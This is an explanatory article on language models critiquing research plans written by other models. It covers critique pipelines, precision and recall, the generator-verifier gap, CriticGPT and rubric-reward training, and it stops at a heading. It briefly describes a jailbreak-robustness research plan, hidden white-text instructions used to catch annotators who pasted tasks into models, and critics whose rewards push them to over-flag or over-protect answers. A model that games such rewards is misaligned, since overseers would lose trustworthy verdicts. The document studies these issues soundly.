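# Language models as critics of research plans written by other models

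## What is a generator-critic pipeline?

In a generator-critic pipeline, one language model (the generator) produces a piece of work and another (the critic) identifies its faults, although the same model can fill both roles. The generator then uses the criticism to revise the work, or a training procedure uses it to change the generator. When the work is a research plan, the critic has to find faults in a study that nobody has carried out yet.

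### From goal to revised draft

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, list the generator-critic pattern among 28 recurring designs for AI agents and describe it as a short chain: generate, critique, revise. Suppose a person supplies the goal of finding out whether a ten-minute breathing exercise at bedtime improves students' sleep. The generator drafts a plan in which forty students who sleep badly do the exercise for four weeks and fill in a sleep questionnaire, already validated on students, before and after. Under this plan, a rise in the average score will count as showing that the exercise works.

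The critic correctly reports that the draft has no control group, which is a serious fault. People tend to join a sleep study when their sleep is at its worst, and many would sleep better a month later anyway, so an average improvement would not show that the exercise caused it. The critic also raises a false alarm. It reports that the questionnaire does not suit students and should be replaced with questions written for this study, but researchers have validated the questionnaire named in the draft on students.

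The generator then revises the plan. It doubles the sample to eighty and randomly assigns half of the students to a waiting list, which fixes the design. It also acts on the mistaken comment and replaces the validated questionnaire with a new one, so it is no longer certain that the scores measure sleep.

A stopping rule ends the loop, either after a fixed number of rounds or when the critic confirms that the work has reached a set level of quality. Huang and Zhou warn that without such a rule, the generator may over-edit the work or alternate between versions. They say that working systems usually make one or two passes. They also distinguish this pattern from a loop that runs until an external test passes, such as a program's test suite. A generator-critic chain ends on a judgment of quality, which is usually the only basis available for stopping work on a research plan.

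Existing systems differ considerably in how they use the critic's feedback. In *Idea2Story* (2026), a system that develops research concepts into full paper narratives, the reviewing model gives both scores and concrete suggestions. The system then recombines methods if novelty is weak, or rewrites the problem or the method if feasibility is doubtful. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) compares such systems, including ResearchAgent, in which fifteen reviewing agents apply five criteria and the system regenerates whole sections over three rounds without adding new evidence. The comparison also includes a pipeline by Si and colleagues, whose novelty filter discards ideas but does not improve the ones it keeps.

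### Revising one plan, or training the generator

Critique at run time, when a finished model is working on a task, changes one plan. The generator receives the comments as text and writes a new version, but its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that fix the model's behaviour) stay the same, so its next plan may well repeat a flaw such as a missing control group. Critique in training changes the weights, and so changes how the generator writes from then on. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of language feedback around how long the effect of feedback lasts. A critic's mistakes can do more harm in training, where a mistaken habit can affect every plan the generator later writes, than at run time, where a mistaken comment spoils one plan.

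Critique often loses detail when it is used for training. Tayal and colleagues describe a range of approaches, from training the model on the whole comment, together with the task and the corrected answer, to training it on a single number. A score of four out of ten doesn't show that the plan lacks a control group, so the generator can only discover by trial which changes raise the score. CycleResearcher, another entry in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, uses critique only to train the next generator, through review scores, and not to revise papers at run time.

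This kind of training is most reliable when the work can be run. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a single model learns to act in turn as generator, critic and refiner of web pages. A browser runs the page before and after the critique, and the results determine the rewards for the generator and refiner. The critic's comments cannot be run, so the critic is rewarded for identifying which requirements the page fails and for how much the page improves after its comments. There is no equivalent way to run and test a research plan.

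### What a research plan is, and why it is hard to check

A research plan is a written proposal of the hypotheses, experiments, controls and measures for a stated research goal, made before any experiments are run. *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on writing such plans. The model receives a research idea of a few sentences and must write a plan with five sections: introduction, key literature, methods, initial experimental design, and resources and ethics. The ideas come from 200 papers that the machine-learning conference ICML highlighted in 2025. Huang and colleagues excluded papers that were public before the tested models' training data ended, because a model trained on a paper could recite its design from memory.

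One of the ideas is to test whether the answers extracted by jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its refusals, are still good. The researchers propose to make models refuse harmless questions with known answers, apply jailbreaks, and measure how far accuracy falls. GPT-5 turned this idea into a plan with about 5,000 short questions, five kinds of attack, a formula for the lost accuracy, and an estimate of computing hours. The plan was then graded against a list of yes/no questions that a model had derived from the published paper. It got a yes for defining a measure of accuracy after a jailbreak and a no for leaving out an analysis of whether accuracy falls more on harder questions.

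That "no" shows the first difficulty, which is that there is no answer key. Two sound plans for the same idea can choose different datasets, attacks and measures. Huang and colleagues therefore tried to restrict the questions to what any reasonable plan for the idea should contain. Eight researchers, each looking at one paper, rated the questions at 4 out of 5 or better on average in every section. Still, the questions are based on what one team happened to do, and a plan without the analysis of difficulty might also be good.

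The benchmark measures coverage, meaning whether a plan mentions what it should, so a plan that covers everything can still fail as a study. On a later set of 100 ICML papers from 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 62.0% alone and 75.1% inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a literature search tool. The reference ceiling, based on plans written from the original papers, was 85.8%. In the section on resources and ethics, the ceiling was lower than GPT-5.5's score alone (51.7% against 59.0%), perhaps because published papers often omit details such as computing hours.

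Running a plan to find out whether it is good may take only days for a small machine learning experiment, but it can take years in other fields. Huang and colleagues also built a test set from the journal *Nature Mental Health*, and the example plan in their instructions for it describes a survey of 202,898 adults in 22 countries, with yearly waves from 2023 to 2027. A badly worded question in the first wave would harm the study for years before the analysis exposed it. Other plans will never be run, because there is no money for them or an ethics board refuses them. Even when a plan is run, the result doesn't settle whether the plan was good. A careful trial of a useless exercise finds no effect even though the trial was well planned, and the sleep study without a control group would quite possibly have reported a success despite its flawed plan.

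The remaining standard is expert opinion, and experts differ. Two annotators who graded 30 plans for Huang and colleagues agreed on 88.4% of the yes/no questions, with a kappa of 0.768 (a measure of agreement that discounts chance), and a third annotator settled the rest. These were narrow questions about whether a plan contains some element, and experts would probably disagree more over whether a plan deserves funding. Language models can also replace human judges. A judge differs from a critic in that it scores the final work in order to measure it. All five models that Huang and colleagues tried as judges were lenient, wrongly answering yes more often than they wrongly answered no.

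### Who reviews, and what the reviewer sees

Critics differ in how they relate to the generator. In *self-critique in the same conversation*, the user asks the model to check what it has just written, with every instruction, draft and discarded option still in its context. *Fresh-session review* gives the work to the same model in a new conversation, without the history of how the work was produced. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes a protocol for this: producing the work, exporting only the finished text, having a new session review it using a standard prompt, and feeding the findings back. The prompt covers facts, internal consistency, fitness for the intended setting, possible misreadings and completeness. *Cross-model critique* gives the work to a different model, usually from another developer.

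These labels don't specify what else the reviewer receives. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a fresh reviewer may get the original request along with the work, or the work alone. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) compares fresh reviewers who read only the design document with fresh reviewers who also read the transcript of its making, which separates the effect of a new session from the effect of hiding the history. The request matters more for research plans than for most code, because a critic that never sees the research goal can notice a missing control group but can't tell that a well-controlled trial answers the wrong question.

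Using a different model as the critic can also change the critic's general ability, not just its origin. According to the logs of Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 produced all the work. The outside reviewers were GPT-5.4 and two versions of Gemini 2.5, which differ in general ability from Claude and from each other. If an outside critic does better, it may be because it is the stronger model.

### Counting true faults and false alarms

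Studies can score a critic's list of faults by its *precision*, the share of reported faults that are real, and its *recall*, the share of real faults that the critic reports. Suppose the sleep plan has two more faults that the critic missed: it has no rule for students who drop out, and it never states how large an improvement would count as success. The critic reported two faults, of which one was real, so its precision is 1/2. It found one of the three real faults, so its recall is 1/3. A critic can easily raise its recall by complaining about everything, but this lowers its precision. Many studies therefore also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. In this example, F1 is 0.4.

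Computing recall requires knowing all the faults, so experimenters usually plant them. Song put five errors into each of 30 pieces of work (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) and used a scoring program to match reported faults to planted ones by location and wording. In fresh-session review, the critic reported an average of 4.5 faults per piece. About 1.4 of these matched planted errors and 3.1 did not, so the critic missed about 3.6 of the five planted errors. Precision was 31.5% and recall was 27.1%.

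These figures depend on how reports are matched to planted errors. The program counts every unmatched report as a false alarm, even if it describes a real flaw that nobody planted, so true precision may be higher than the score. A correct report can also fail to match because of unexpected wording. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* uses language models as matchers and tests them on findings already known to be genuine or sham. The matchers accepted 3,362 of 3,384 genuine findings and 26 of 2,256 sham ones. If *s* is the share of genuine findings accepted, *f* the share of sham findings accepted and *p* the observed recall, the corrected recall is (*p* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). At these rates the correction is small, changing an observed recall of 50% to 49.7%. Recall can't be calculated for a real research plan, because nobody has a full list of its flaws.

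### The accounts of one round

A good list of faults is of use only if the revision leaves the plan better than it was. Divide the plan into items, each of them either sound or faulty, and let *a* be the share that is sound now. The fix rate *f* (no longer the rate of accepted shams) is the share of faulty items that the revision repairs, and the break rate *b* is the share of sound items that it spoils. After one round,

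new share sound = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Take a plan of 100 items with *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.3. The revision spoils 6 of the 60 sound items and repairs 12 of the 40 faulty ones, so the share of sound items rises to 0.66. If *f* is only 0.1, the revision repairs 4 items and still spoils 6, and the share falls to 0.58. A round of revision improves the plan when (1 − *a*)*f* is greater than *ab*. With *b* at 0.1, a plan that is 60% sound needs *f* above 0.15 to improve, while a plan that is 90% sound needs *f* above 0.9 because it has few faulty items to repair. The same critic can therefore help a weak generator and harm a strong one. Over many rounds with constant rates, the share of sound items settles at a level that depends only on *f* and *b*.

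The formula gives every item the same weight, although some faults matter more than others. Suppose the checklist for the sleep plan has ten items, three of them faulty. The revision repaired one faulty item and spoiled one sound one, so *f* is 1/3, *b* is 1/7, and the share of sound items stays at 0.7. Few researchers would call the two versions equally good, though they might disagree about whether the trial without a control group or the trial with a doubtful measure is worse.

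Precision and recall affect the two rates but don't determine them. A generator rarely repairs a fault that the critic hasn't reported, so low recall keeps *f* low, and each false alarm may lead the generator to spoil something sound. But the generator may also botch the repair of a real fault, or ignore a false alarm, as it should have done with the questionnaire.

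## Why can a critic help at all?

A critic may help even when it is no more capable than the generator and has the same knowledge. The usual explanation is that judging work is easier than producing it. Solving a sudoku can take an hour, but checking the finished grid for repeated digits takes a minute, and one repeated digit is enough to reject it. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the *generator-verifier gap*.

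### When judging is easier than producing

The gap between finding an answer and checking one is clearest in computational problems. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and ends where it began. Finding one in a large network can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves a related result for language models that grade an answer by how likely they are to write it, compared with the model they started from. Such a model can become a verifier without first learning to write correct answers, because its chance of writing one can grow by no more than a constant factor in the process. If that chance starts at one in a billion and the factor is ten, it rises to at most one in a hundred million.

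*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes this computational gap from a factual one (recognising a name is easier than recalling it) and an aesthetic one (a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it). Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and further training on unrelated facts damaged their recall more than their recognition. The gap appeared mainly at intermediate amounts of data, because models with too little data could do neither task and models with enough could usually do both well. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on stock-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers.

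The argument therefore has conditions. There must be a check that takes less work than producing the thing, the critic must know enough to carry it out, and the standard for passing must be available when the critic reads the work. The critic must also leave sound work alone, and this condition becomes more demanding as the generator improves. Davidson and colleagues compare a verifier with a trivial rule that always gives the commoner verdict. If *α* is the share of candidates that are wrong,

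useful accuracy = accuracy − max(*α*, 1 − *α*)

When one candidate in ten is wrong, approving everything is right 90% of the time, so a verifier has to be more than 90% accurate to improve on that. This comparison gives equal weight to missed faults and false alarms, which is a poor assumption for a research plan, where a missed fault could waste a year's work.

### Other reasons a critic might help

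A critic can also help because it has information the generator lacks, such as test results or a paper that came out last month. In training, the grader sometimes has a rubric that the generator doesn't.

A critic may also help because it is a second attempt at finding faults. If the generator overlooks 30% of possible faults, and an equally able critic independently overlooks 30% of those, 9% remain. The improvement depends on that independence, because all 30% remain if the critic overlooks the same faults as the generator.

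The sleep study shows all three. Noticing that a plan has no control group is easier than designing a good trial. Learning that researchers have validated the questionnaire on students may take a literature search. A second reading can catch the missing rule for students who drop out, even without special skill or knowledge.

These explanations need different experiments. Comparing the same critic with and without a tool measures the value of extra information. Asking the generator to revise without a critique, or to start again with the same amount of compute, measures the value of another attempt. If a critique from the same model, with the same information, still improves the plan more than either of these, then judging the plan was probably easier than writing it.

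### Critique as a method of oversight

Interest in model-written critique grew out of *scalable oversight*, the AI safety problem of how people can supervise models whose work is too hard for them to check unaided. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models both to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected the setting to a video game.

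Human reviewers who saw eight model-written critiques of each summary reported about 50% more faults than reviewers who worked alone. To test whether they were just accepting bad suggestions, the researchers also asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Reviewers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers of these summaries accepted 71% of the critiques from assisted reviewers as valid and 73% of those from unassisted reviewers, so the assisted critiques were nearly as reliable.

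Saunders and colleagues also measured three abilities of the same model on one scale. For *generation*, they measured the average quality of a single answer. For *discrimination*, the model wrote two answers and kept the one it rated less likely to contain a flaw. For *critique*, the model wrote two answers and criticised both, and the answer to keep was chosen based on a person's assessment of the critiques. Picking one of two answers at random would be no better on average than writing one, so any improvement must come from telling the two apart.

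Discrimination and critique both beat generation, except where the model couldn't do the task at all. This is fairly direct evidence for the generator-verifier gap, because the same model did all three with the same information. Discrimination also beat critique on summaries, by about the same margin in small and large models, which suggests that models can detect flaws they don't put into words. The discriminator may also have recognised the style of a writer whose summaries tended to be poor. On addition and reading comprehension, critique beat discrimination.

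The evidence that critique improves revision was weaker. Revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model first selected the best of several critiques. Selecting the best of eight revisions written without a critique may have worked even better. So at least part of the benefit comes from making a second attempt and having some way to choose between the results.

### CriticGPT

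Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the idea to code from real ChatGPT tasks. Contractors planted subtle bugs in model-written programs, described each bug as if they had caught it in review, and then ranked several critiques of the altered program. OpenAI explained that the contractors could easily tell which critiques had caught the bug because they had planted it themselves. OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family.

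CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the humans' shorter reviews, and less to gaps in their knowledge or the difficulty of the bugs, so part of the models' advantage came from more thorough reviews. Raters preferred model critiques to human ones in more than 80% of comparisons on planted bugs. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons, which is a better guide to ordinary use. CriticGPT also learned to overlook kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and any critic of plans that learns from planted flaws could do the same.

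The team also trained classifiers to predict only whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the planted bug about 54% of the time. Saunders and colleagues had found the opposite on summaries, where models were better at discrimination than at critique. At least in code, asking a model for a specific fault can evidently bring out knowledge that a yes/no verdict misses.

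CriticGPT raised fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than ChatGPT, but many more than people did. Longer critiques caught more bugs and also raised more false alarms. To control this trade-off, the team generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + *w* × number of comments

A larger *w* favours longer lists, which contain more real faults and more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could not say which balance of the two would be best for training a generator.

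People working with CriticGPT started from its draft critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added any. Their critiques covered about as much as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer false alarms, though still more than those of unaided people. Raters preferred the joint critiques to unaided human ones in 60% of comparisons. The critic mostly supplied the coverage, and the person removed some of the errors, a step that is missing when a pipeline sends every comment straight to the generator.

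The critic was also useful outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which were not code. They then showed reviewers the answers in which the critic reported a problem. In 24% of cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed supposedly flawless answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. This comparison probably overstates the critic's usefulness, because the critic had already reported a problem in every answer in the first group, and the reviewers could read its critique.

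Critiques gave no significant help in a harder test, where contractors had twenty minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem was correct, without running the code. The team had sampled ChatGPT many times to get any correct solutions, while the critic had only one attempt at critiquing each solution. The team suspects that this difference in computing explains the failure. A research plan selected from many drafts could be difficult to critique for the same reason, since its remaining faults may be the ones that are hard to see.

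### What followed CriticGPT

OpenAI's later work gave the reviewer more information. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, compared GPT-5 reading only a proposed change with GPT-5 able to search the whole codebase and run code. With the extra access, it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. The model was the same in both cases, so an easier task can't explain the gain. By October 2025, their reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external code changes a day. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led the author to alter the code. The author may have acted on some comments that were wrong, so the 46% doesn't measure how many were right.

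Trębacz and colleagues report a comment only if its expected benefit is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that a correct comment on a plan saves ten hours, checking any comment takes one, and acting on a false alarm wastes three. A comment is then worth making if its chance of being correct is above about 31%. If a fault could ruin a five-year study, much less certain comments are worth making. The best critic for automated training catches more faults and raises more false alarms than the best critic for people, because training can tolerate more false alarms.

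The reviewer could also recover a large share of known serious faults with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. This supports the generator-verifier gap, the idea that checking work is easier than producing it, but only for faults that an earlier reviewer had found and a person had confirmed. As the reviewer's computing decreased, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code.

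### Critiques from a weaker model, and critiques of another answer

A critic doesn't have to be as capable as the generator. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and revise each answer after a critique by the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. With one answer per problem, the small model scored 40.00% and the large one 71.67%. After the small model's critiques, the large one scored 75.00%, solving 45 problems instead of 43, a difference that could easily be chance. When each method had two or four tries, and a problem counted as solved if any try succeeded, the critiques made no difference.

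A second pair of models, Phi-4-14B with the smaller Phi-4-mini as critic, improved only slightly on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (50.51% to 51.99%). The pair improved much more on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions (61.61% to 72.11%). The experiments didn't include revision without a critique, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the critic and how much from having a second attempt.

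With this second pair, Jin and colleagues also took a critique of one of the strong model's answers and applied it to all the model's answers to the same question. The "best" critique was one that had previously turned a wrong answer into a right one, if any had, and the "worst" was one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The scores are percentages of questions with at least one correct answer in four or sixteen tries.

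| Critique | GPQA, 4 tries | GPQA, 16 tries | IFEval, 4 tries | IFEval, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.75 | 83.84 | 72.33 | 77.82 |
| Written for the answer | 77.27 | 90.40 | 84.64 | 90.76 |
| Best, shared | 80.30 | 92.42 | 85.98 | 90.94 |
| Random, shared | 72.22 | 87.37 | 83.01 | 88.54 |
| Worst, shared | 68.18 | 83.33 | 81.58 | 87.99 |

On IFEval, scores with even the worst shared critique are 9 or 10 points higher than with no critique. This suggests that critique does more than diagnose faults in the answer at hand. Most of the gain may come from a reminder of the instructions and a chance to revise. The content clearly matters more on the science questions, where a random shared critique did worse than no critique at four tries and better at sixteen.

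The best shared critiques were selected using the correct answers, and a critique that has already led to the right answer may contain a strong hint of it, which makes their success less surprising. All the critiques also concerned the same question, so the result doesn't show that general advice carries over from one problem to another. Small differences in the table may be noise. With one try, there is only one critique to choose from, so every critique condition should score the same, but their IFEval scores ranged from 68.29% to 73.81%.

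Critique may help in two ways. It can identify a fault in the draft, or it can remind the generator of something the task requires. The question "Could the students have improved without the exercise?" would help almost any draft of the sleep study, so a fixed checklist could include it and no critic would be needed. "Replace the questionnaire" helps only a draft with a bad questionnaire and would make other drafts worse. If much of the benefit comes from reminders, an improved plan is weak evidence that the critic understood the original draft.

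Two existing designs could help separate these effects. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) pairs model feedback on one paper with human reviews of another paper in the same field. If the feedback overlaps with those reviews almost as much as with human reviews of the same paper, it is generic. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), a study of translation, varies the wording and detail of a critique while keeping its score, main issue and recommendation fixed. For research plans, one could compare revisions made after a critique of the plan, a critique of a different plan, or only an instruction to revise.

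### How critics learn, and what the reward misses

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate human critiques, and CriticGPT learned from human rankings. Both methods need a great deal of skilled labour. Rewarding a critique when the revision that follows it succeeds needs less of it. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method of this kind, called CTRL. A model first writes critiques of programs after seeing the results of running them, and the critic learns to imitate these critiques. The critic then trains by reinforcement learning. The generator revises its program in response to a critique, a test environment checks the revision, and the critic is rewarded if the revision passes.

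*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a conflict in this kind of reward. A critic has to judge whether the work is good (*discrimination*) and give feedback that improves it (*helpfulness*), but a reward based only on the revised answer encourages helpfulness and often fails to encourage discrimination. Suppose the critic wrongly calls a correct answer false and the generator doesn't change it. The final answer is still correct, so the critic gets full reward for a false alarm. If the critic rightly rejects a wrong answer and the generator then fails to fix it, the critic gets no reward.

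In experiments on school mathematics, rewarding the critic either for a correct revision or for the change in correctness made it over-cautious. It protected answers that were already right but led to few repairs. A third version of the reward gave 1.0 when a wrong answer became right and 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. This made the critic aggressive, which raised the fix rate but did not effectively lower the break rate. Under all three rewards, the critic got better at judging either correct or incorrect answers and worse at judging the other kind.

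Xi and colleagues therefore train the critic in two stages. The first rewards it only for correct verdicts on the original answer. The second rewards successful revisions, keeps a smaller reward for correct verdicts, and penalises the critic for drifting far from its first-stage behaviour. On the MATH benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter generator scored 45.74% without a critic, 53.86% with a CTRL critic and 58.40% with the two-stage critic. Verdict accuracy was 71.42% for the CTRL critic and 85.20% for the two-stage critic.

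A critic's poor discrimination between sound and flawed work is easy to overlook if one measures only the revised work. With a 3-billion-parameter model, removing the protections for discrimination from the second stage cut verdict accuracy from 82.8% to 77.7%, but the accuracy of revised answers fell only from 48.6% to 47.3%. In a pipeline for plans, the same critic may also decide when revision should stop. A critic that gives helpful suggestions but unreliable verdicts could improve a weak plan and then keep changing it after it is sound, or approve it too early.

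All these rewards need correct answers or working tests, which research plans lack. Jin and colleagues train the generator to answer as it would after a good critique, but their method also needs correct answers because it keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct. On science questions, the average score rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67%, then fell to 39.26% by the last round.

### Plans whose merit depends on unknown results

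Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating an answer isn't always easier than generating one. Judging an answer about how to solve climate change may require answers to economic questions, and those may depend on forecasts of the climate's effects. Judging a research plan often requires working through a similar chain of questions.

Take the number of students in the sleep study. A standard approximation for comparing two equal groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, is

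students per group = 16/*d*²

where *d* is the difference between the group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. With 40 students in each group, the study can reliably detect a *d* of about 0.63. If the true *d* is 0.3, it needs about 178 in each group. A critic can check this arithmetic in seconds and can look for earlier trials that suggest a likely value of *d*. But if nobody has tested this exercise on students, neither the critic nor the generator knows the value, and reading the plan more carefully won't reveal it.

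Critics may also struggle with new research topics. Davidson and colleagues found no advantage for verification where models had seen too little data, and new topics have little literature almost by definition. They also found that after an invented fact changed, models stated the new version but still confirmed the old one as well. If the same happens with research methods, a critic could approve a plan that uses a measure researchers have since abandoned, even though it would recommend the newer measure if asked. This inference extrapolates from single facts taught to fairly small models.

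The case for a critic is therefore strongest for faults that would undermine a study whatever its results, such as a missing control group or a measure that doesn't match the hypothesis. It is much weaker for choosing between sound plans. Suppose one well-controlled trial would test the breathing exercise and another would test later morning lectures. A critic can check both designs, but which trial deserves the money depends largely on how well each intervention works, which the trials are meant to find out.

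## Does training against a critic improve research plans?

Training against a critic has produced research plans that machine learning experts prefer, although the researchers did not carry out any of the plans. This training needs a score for every plan the model writes, and research plans have no tests or answer key to supply one. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, took their scoring standard from published papers. They had a language model turn each paper into a research goal and a list of requirements for a good plan, and showed the list only to the critic.

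### Turning papers into rewards

Llama 4 Maverick read each paper and described up to three insights in it. For each insight, it wrote a goal describing the problem as the researchers faced it beforehand, a rubric of 15 requirements that any valid plan should meet, and a reference solution summarising what the paper did. Claude Sonnet 4 then cut each rubric to ten items and kept the best goal from each paper. The resulting dataset, ResearchPlanGen, covers machine learning, medicine and preprints from eight quantitative subjects. The machine learning part has 6,872 goals for training and 685 for testing.

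One goal is to design a method that automatically improves the documentation language models read when they use software tools. About half of its rubric items repeat the goal's stated requirements, such as handling many tools. The rest check for things the goal doesn't mention, such as a rule for when to stop rewriting the documentation. That rule comes from the original paper, and a good plan might not need it. The yes/no questions in Huang and colleagues' benchmark have the same weakness.

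The generator and the critic both start as Qwen3-30B, an open model. Training changes the generator, while the critic remains a frozen copy of the original. For each rubric item, the critic finds the relevant part of the plan and lists which of seven general guidelines it violates. To pass, that part of the plan must:

- meet the whole requirement
- give specific details
- have no overlooked flaw that matters
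- justify its choices
- avoid needless cost and effort
- raise no ethical problem
- fit with the rest of the plan

An item counts as satisfied only if the critic lists no violations. The reward is

reward = satisfied items / all items − format penalty

The penalty is 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or isn't enclosed in the required tags, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfies seven of ten items therefore scores 0.7 at 750 words and −0.3 at 751. Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans grew much longer in early experiments. A longer plan touches on more rubric items, and model graders tend to score longer plans higher anyway.

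The generator writes eight plans for each goal, and training makes the plans that score above the group's average more likely. The generator learns only from the score and never receives the critic's list of violations. The critic has the rubric and the reference solution, which makes its task easier than the generator's and creates a generator-verifier gap even though both are the same model.

Experiments with a smaller generator, Qwen3-4B, show which parts of the method matter. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the plans by the share of rubric items they satisfied.

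| Training | Items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitating the reference solutions | 3.4% |
| Critic with general guidelines only | 20.9% |
| Critic with goal-specific rubrics only | 19.8% |
| Critic with both | 29.7% |

Training against a critic that had no rubric for the particular goal produced about half of the full gain. Training also carried over between fields. The 30-billion-parameter model trained on medical goals improved by a relative 15% on machine learning goals, and it did better on preprints than the model trained on them. Much of what the generator learned was therefore probably general good practice, such as being specific and justifying choices.

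Imitation did badly because the model copied the style of the reference solutions, even their first word, while ignoring requirements stated in the goal. The reference solutions were also poor examples, satisfying only 24.1% of the items, because Llama had left out important details when it summarised the papers. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a model would learn from imitating good plans.

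### What the experts preferred

In the human study, 25 experts compared plans from the trained and untrained 30-billion-parameter models on 100 machine learning goals. Three experts assessed each goal, and each had 45 minutes per goal, for a total of 225 hours. After catching one annotator using a language model during a pilot, Goel and colleagues hid instructions in white text in the guidelines to expose anyone who pasted the task into a model.

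The experts gave the trained model's plans an average of 7.89 out of 10 for usefulness, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's. On the study's scale, 8 means the plan is clear and has only minor mistakes but still needs some further human insight.

| What the experts compared | Trained model won |
|---|---|
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Expected outcomes if carried out exactly | 73.4% |
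| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The trained model wrote more thorough plans that were also harder to carry out. The reward helps explain this. Each extra requirement a plan covers earns a tenth of a point, while an extra step loses points only if the critic flags it. The sleep plan could meet more requirements by adding wrist sensors, a daily diary and a second comparison exercise, but the added work could make the students drop out.

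Goal-specific rubrics seem to strengthen this tendency. Model graders compared two versions of the smaller generator, one trained with both goal-specific rubrics and general guidelines, the other with general guidelines alone. They preferred the first version in 85.3% of cases for soundness, but in only 16.2% for feasibility.

The 70% preference rate is good evidence that training improved the plans on average, but the experts seem to have agreed little about which particular plans were better. All three preferred the trained model's plan on 31 goals and the untrained model's on two. If each expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, whatever the goal, we would expect about 34 and three.

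The experts also judged 84% of the rubric items to be necessary for a good plan. When they graded the plans themselves, they found that the trained model's plans satisfied 79.8% of the items and the untrained model's satisfied 73.8%. The difference is fairly small, partly because the experts leniently counted an item as satisfied if the plan addressed it at all.

### How well model graders match the experts

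Goel and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 compare the same pairs of plans. The models' majority verdict matched the experts' on 69.2% of the goals, but chance could account for much of this. Two graders who never read the plans, and who each pick the trained model's plan at random 70% of the time, will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs. Cohen's kappa (*κ*) corrects for chance agreement:

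*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 56%, so kappa is (0.692 − 0.562)/(1 − 0.562), or 0.297. This means the models got about 30% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The margin of error for kappa is about ±0.2.

GPT-5 and Gemini matched the experts about equally often (75.3% and 73.9% of the goals), but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.441 and 0.269. Gemini chose the trained model's plan so often that it would have agreed with the experts on many goals even if it couldn't tell good plans from bad. Claude matched the experts on 50.0% of the goals, with a kappa of 0.076. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the experts, because no grader can closely match a majority verdict that might have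 changed with three different people.

On individual rubric items, the models were much stricter than the experts. They agreed with 89–98% of the experts' "unsatisfied" marks but only 22–49% of the "satisfied" ones. Huang and colleagues had found model judges too lenient with plans. The difference may come from the instructions, because ResearchPlanGen's graders had to check every item against seven guidelines.

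Outside machine learning, the only evidence comes from models grading the plans. On medical goals, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all gave higher rubric scores to the model trained on medicine than to the untrained one. But when the graders chose the better of two plans, GPT-5 chose the trained model's plan in 60.7% of comparisons and Gemini in 69.1%, while Claude chose it in only 28.5%.

### When the critic's scores keep rising

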